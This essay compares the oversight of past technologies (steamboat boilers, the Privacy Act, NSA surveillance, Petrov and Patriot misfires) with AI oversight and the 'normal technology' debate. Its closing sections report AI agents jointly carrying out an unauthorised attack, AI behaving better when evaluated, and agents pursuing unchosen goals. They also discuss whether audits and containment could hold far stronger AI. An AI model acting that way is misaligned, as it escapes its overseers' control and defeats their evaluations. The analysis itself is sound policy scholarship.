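In the early 19th century, steamboats often exploded on the Mississippi and other western rivers of the United States. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that the explosions mostly happened at or near docks. Crews kept up steam while they loaded, because rebuilding the pressure took valuable time. But the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, the fire heated the exposed metal, and the weakened boiler could burst.

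The boat's engineer had the power to prevent this but often lacked the knowledge. Some engineers had trained for only three months. They knew that explosions tended to follow low water, but not why.

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress then passed the first federal safety regulation, which required boiler inspections twice a year. It barred anyone with an interest in making steam engines from serving as an inspector, but boat owners paid the inspectors $5 per inspection, which was their only income from the job. The law also gave no criteria for passing a boiler, and looking at one revealed little about its strength. Many inspectors rubber-stamped boilers through perfunctory or fraudulent inspections.

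The Act of 1852 fixed much of this. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so the crew couldn't tamper with it. Passenger steamboats couldn't get their papers until they complied. According to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, the president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the system.

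Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no significant effect on explosions but the 1852 law had a large one. Explosions fell from 0.0079 per million person-miles in 1852 to 0.0022 in 1853. From 1853 to 1860, they averaged about 63% below what earlier trends predicted. The gap narrowed from 77% to 42% over those years because the researchers expected boats to become safer even without the law. The average explosion rate had already roughly halved between 1831–35 and 1847–51, helped by better equipment such as a pump that kept working while the boat was docked.

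Death tolls from the period should be treated with some caution. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the Act. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in the whole of 1852. The entry may include deaths on other waters, but the difference is large.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite steamboats as an industry in which companies competed at the expense of safety until regulation made them bear the cost. The evidence only partly supports this, since technical progress also accounted for much of the improvement in safety. Both Acts required a person to check the machine, but only the second gave the inspector a proper test and an income that didn't depend on the owner. A doctor who works for a health insurer is in some ways closer to the inspector of 1838.

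Congress considered its first bill in 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour, but took another 28 years to pass a law that worked. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists the obstacles: owners objected, experts disagreed about the causes, and legislators doubted that the Constitution let them interfere with private property.

### How electricity changed war

Electricity's effect on war was harder to regulate because electricity had no equivalent of the boiler. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly, slowly and partly through the civilian economy. Electricity became such a technology in the 1870s and 1880s. Militaries used it for searchlights, radio, submarine engines and systems that aimed weapons. It played a notable part in the First World War, and its military uses multiplied between the wars. Electrified factories could also produce more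 for the front.

Electricity lit hospitals and drove submarines, so a government that wanted to limit its military effects would have had trouble deciding what to ban. Countries instead negotiated rules about particular weapons and conduct in war. AI raises the same problem, since a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover planning software like Maven.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that armed forces benefit most from a technology if their country has a strong civilian industry in it. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it did not match Britain's 1910 electricity output per person until 1930 and could not take full advantage of the technology. If AI follows this pattern, governments will depend on commercial suppliers, which helps explain why the Pentagon fought so hard over Anthropic's two exceptions.

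The American military has adopted some AI faster than this history might suggest. It began Project Maven in 2017, and nine years later the software supported almost all American strikes on Iran. The comparison is imprecise, though, because Maven is one application and armies also had a few electrical devices early on. Electricity took several decades to transform warfare as a whole, and AI could also take a long time.

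### Government data banks and the Privacy Act

Computers made it much easier for the American government to combine and search its files on citizens. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975) traces the response back to House subcommittee hearings in 1965. Later committees examined national data banks, credit bureaus and the effect of computers on privacy.

The most influential report was *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), by an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare. Its chapter on the side effects of computerised records has sections on excessive data, easy access and technicians as record keepers. The concern about technicians was their distance from the people described in the files and the people who used the files, whom they might never meet.

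The committee proposed a Code of Fair Information Practices, under which no organisation should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record says about them, correct it, and stop others from using it for a new purpose without their consent. The organisation should make sure the data are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

Congress turned much of this into law in the Privacy Act of 1974. The House Committee on Government Operations said in its report that the bill aimed to protect privacy from the misuse of federal records. History News Network argues that the common explanation of the Act as a reaction to the Watergate scandal leaves out a long debate about computers. The *New York Times* wrote at the time of an attempt to "tame the new computer technology".

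The Act is a useful precedent because it regulates what the government may keep and share before anyone makes a decision. But it has exceptions for law enforcement and for sharing that counts as "routine use", and it covers federal agencies, not businesses in general. That last limit matters more now that companies have enormous files of their own, some of which the government can buy.

### Internet advertising and the disclosures of 2013

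In 1994 the browser company Netscape introduced the cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning visitor. Advertising firms soon used cookies to follow people from site to site and infer their interests. Much of the resulting loss of privacy was intended-use harm, because it came from correct inferences, which were what the advertisers wanted. The EU's GDPR took effect in 2018, 24 years after the first cookies. The United States has relied mainly on state laws and rules for particular industries.

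In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk and obtained users' data from large internet companies. Some of the documents indicated that the agency picked out computers to hack by using a Google cookie that served commercial tracking and was not designed for state use.

Judges on a special court provided a human check on the phone records programme, which they repeatedly approved from 2006. But they met in secret and heard only the government's side, so people whose records were collected could not object. Congress ended the programme in 2015, about 14 years after it began but only two years after the public learned of it. Secrecy seems to have caused more of the delay than slow lawmaking. The agency's collection from internet companies continued under a separate law.

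| Technology | Harm | What reduced it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Boiler explosions | Better equipment, then independent tests and licences | 28 years from the first bill to an effective law |
| Electricity | More destructive war | Nothing aimed at electricity itself | No clear end |
| Government computers | Secret or misused files | Limits on federal agencies' records | 9 years from the first hearings to the Privacy Act |
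| Internet advertising | Tracking across websites | Data protection law, in part | 24 years from the first cookies to the GDPR |
| Phone networks | Secret bulk collection of records | Disclosure, then an Act of Congress | 14 years from the start, 2 from disclosure |

These periods are only roughly comparable because they start from different kinds of events. Passing a law also doesn't prove that the harm fell. Only the steamboat case has figures for what happened afterwards, and in that case the first law failed.

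### Petrov and the Patriot crews

The closest precedent for AI in targeting is the use of computers to detect attacks. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon after, four more. Relations between the two countries were unusually tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

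Petrov told his superiors that the missile warning was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Petrov could not have launched a counterattack himself, but his report would have reached leaders who had only minutes to decide.

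Twenty years later, American crews operating the Patriot air defence system faced a similar problem and got it wrong. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it returned to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

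A British military inquiry found that the crew who fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

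Of the four conditions of effective oversight, Petrov and the Patriot crew differed little in power and intentions. Petrov could call the alarm false, the crew could hold their fire, and all of them wanted to protect their own side. They differed most in their access to the facts. Petrov could compare the alarm with ground radar and with what he knew about nuclear war, while the crew had little information to check the computer's classification against. The crew's training also made it harder for them to show the self-control that Petrov did.

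The risks of waiting also differed for Petrov and the Patriot crew. If Petrov waited, his superiors could still have received a radar warning a few minutes later. The Patriot crew believed a missile might be heading for their own position, so a minute's hesitation could have killed them. An institution that wants people to question the machine has to give them a way to do so that is unlikely to get them killed.

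The number of friendly aircraft made matters worse. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, and that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With three million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce three false targets. The task force recommended giving operators more control because the Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

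Petrov's success is weaker evidence for human control than its fame suggests. He later put the chance that the alarm was real at about 50-50, and a different officer might have passed it on. A less famous false alarm, in November 1979, is more reassuring. A training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, but officers checked satellites and radar, which showed nothing. That check relied less on one man's intuition because it used separate sources of evidence.

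### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology that will follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity. They distinguish the invention of a new method from the products that companies build with it, and both from diffusion, the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. They expect diffusion to take decades, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

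They also expect people to keep control. But they don't think a person should approve every action, because requiring approval gives up most of the benefit of automation. As a result, the approver tends to start approving actions without checking them, or a competitor with fewer safeguards wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that automatically stop the system when it crosses a set threshold. They predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

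Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends partly on incentives. They argue that badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can fill the gaps. The example of Waymo supports this, since it had a better safety record than rivals such as Cruise, which lost its licence and shut down. Cigna's PxDx fits their argument less well, because an insurer can profit from wrongly refusing a claim. They recognise this kind of problem in social media, where it is much harder than in transport to prove that a product caused a given harm.

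The essay excludes military AI, which it says has unique dynamics, and so leaves out two of the most serious cases, Gaza and Iran. It does cover mass surveillance, which it counts among the most important risks if AI is normal.

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not cautious hospitals or courts. It cites studies in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People could do this without waiting for their institutions because a chatbot needs no installation or training course.

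In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that diffusion depends on how much people use AI and what for, not just on whether they have access to it. They point out that surveys of doctors include uses such as transcribing dictated notes. In one survey, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. This seems inconsistent with the 76% figure, but the surveys probably counted different things.

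More recent evidence supports parts of both positions. By late 2026, more than a billion people used AI, but The Decoder reported Anthropic data showing that agents were common in software development and rare elsewhere. Driverless taxis have spread city by city after many years of development. Maven, however, has become central to American targeting, and US immigration officials planned to share face scanning with police across the country. Adoption seems slowest where institutions bear the risk of their own mistakes or need a regulator's permission, and faster where other people bear the risk.

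The average speed of adoption is also a poor guide to the harm that a single powerful user can do. If 95% of the world's armies took 30 years to adopt AI targeting, civilians would still be in danger from the 5% that adopted it sooner.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier inventions. The objection is logically correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor's guide says their main claim is that harm and benefit arise when people deploy a system, so governments and institutions have many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that their essay's forecast depends partly on policies it recommends. If governments don't adopt those policies, the slow, controlled future it predicts becomes less likely.

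The deepest disagreement is about much stronger systems. The AI Futures Project accepts that audits and access limits work for now, but doubts they would contain an AI far more capable than its overseers. It compares these measures to ordinary computer security, which stops common criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. They also argue that self-improving AI would still run into limits outside the laboratory, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

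In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two teams later agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. If such systems arrived within a decade, both teams would stop calling AI normal. They also agreed that people should treat every current system as possibly misaligned, meaning it may not act as its developers intend, and should not give it autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. The dispute therefore matters less for present-day oversight than its tone suggests.

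### Five possible differences

Unlike a boiler or an electric motor, AI can judge who is a militant or who needs medical care. Earlier computers made some such judgements, as the Patriot's classifications show, so AI differs from them mainly in scope. The scope matters for oversight because AI extends machine judgement into areas where people may never learn that it was wrong. An inspector could test a boiler against a known pressure, and a false missile alarm eventually proves false, but there is often no such test for whether a patient needed another week in a nursing home.

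AI can also replace staff whose refusal was a check on their employer. Earlier machines replaced workers too, and some of those workers could have gone on strike. What AI adds is the ability to do the reading and interpretation that once limited how many people a state could watch. If each of n employees would independently refuse or report an abusive programme with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is

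1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each employee independently has a 5% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is about 58% for 17 employees but under 10% for two. These numbers are only illustrative, because real employees influence each other and many would never see enough to object. But one person can be enough, as Snowden showed. Two months after his disclosures began, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that the agency planned to cut about 90% of its system administrators and automate much of their work. The plan was a reasonable security measure, but it would also remove possible whistleblowers. Of all the differences, this one bears most directly on harm from intended use, because it weakens people who might object to the purpose itself.

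Generative AI has reached people faster than personal computers or the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But most people used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their guide, they explain that adoption feels sudden because a new AI feature can reach everyone at once, whereas early internet users had time to learn while they waited for cheaper computers and faster connections. Institutions also have less time to adapt, and the history of steamboats and web cookies suggests that lawmakers need a lot of it.

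Dependence on a few suppliers is less new. IBM dominated the computer market in the 1960s, and a handful of companies came to dominate internet advertising. AI suppliers differ because they also shape what the machine refuses to do, as the Anthropic dispute showed. When many institutions rely on the same supplier, one flaw can affect many of them at once, but regulators also have fewer companies to inspect. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless favour making powerful AI widely available, because they worry more about concentrated power. Models that anyone can download and run already weaken a supplier's control, with both good and bad effects.

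AI can also act in ways that its operators did not choose. Boilers and the Patriot did this in a crude sense, but neither could plan. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had worked together on an attack that the company had not authorised. Such a system is harder to test than a boiler because it may behave better when it is being evaluated. The two teams in Asterisk agree that current AI systems are often misaligned in ways that evaluations miss.

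The pursuit of goals that nobody chose is the sharpest break with earlier technologies, but it played no established part in Gaza, the Minab strike, the wrongful arrests or the insurers' refusals. In those cases people chose the purpose, and the machines made more ordinary mistakes. Agents that pursue unchosen goals would add to these dangers, and would need containment that works even when nobody has noticed anything wrong.
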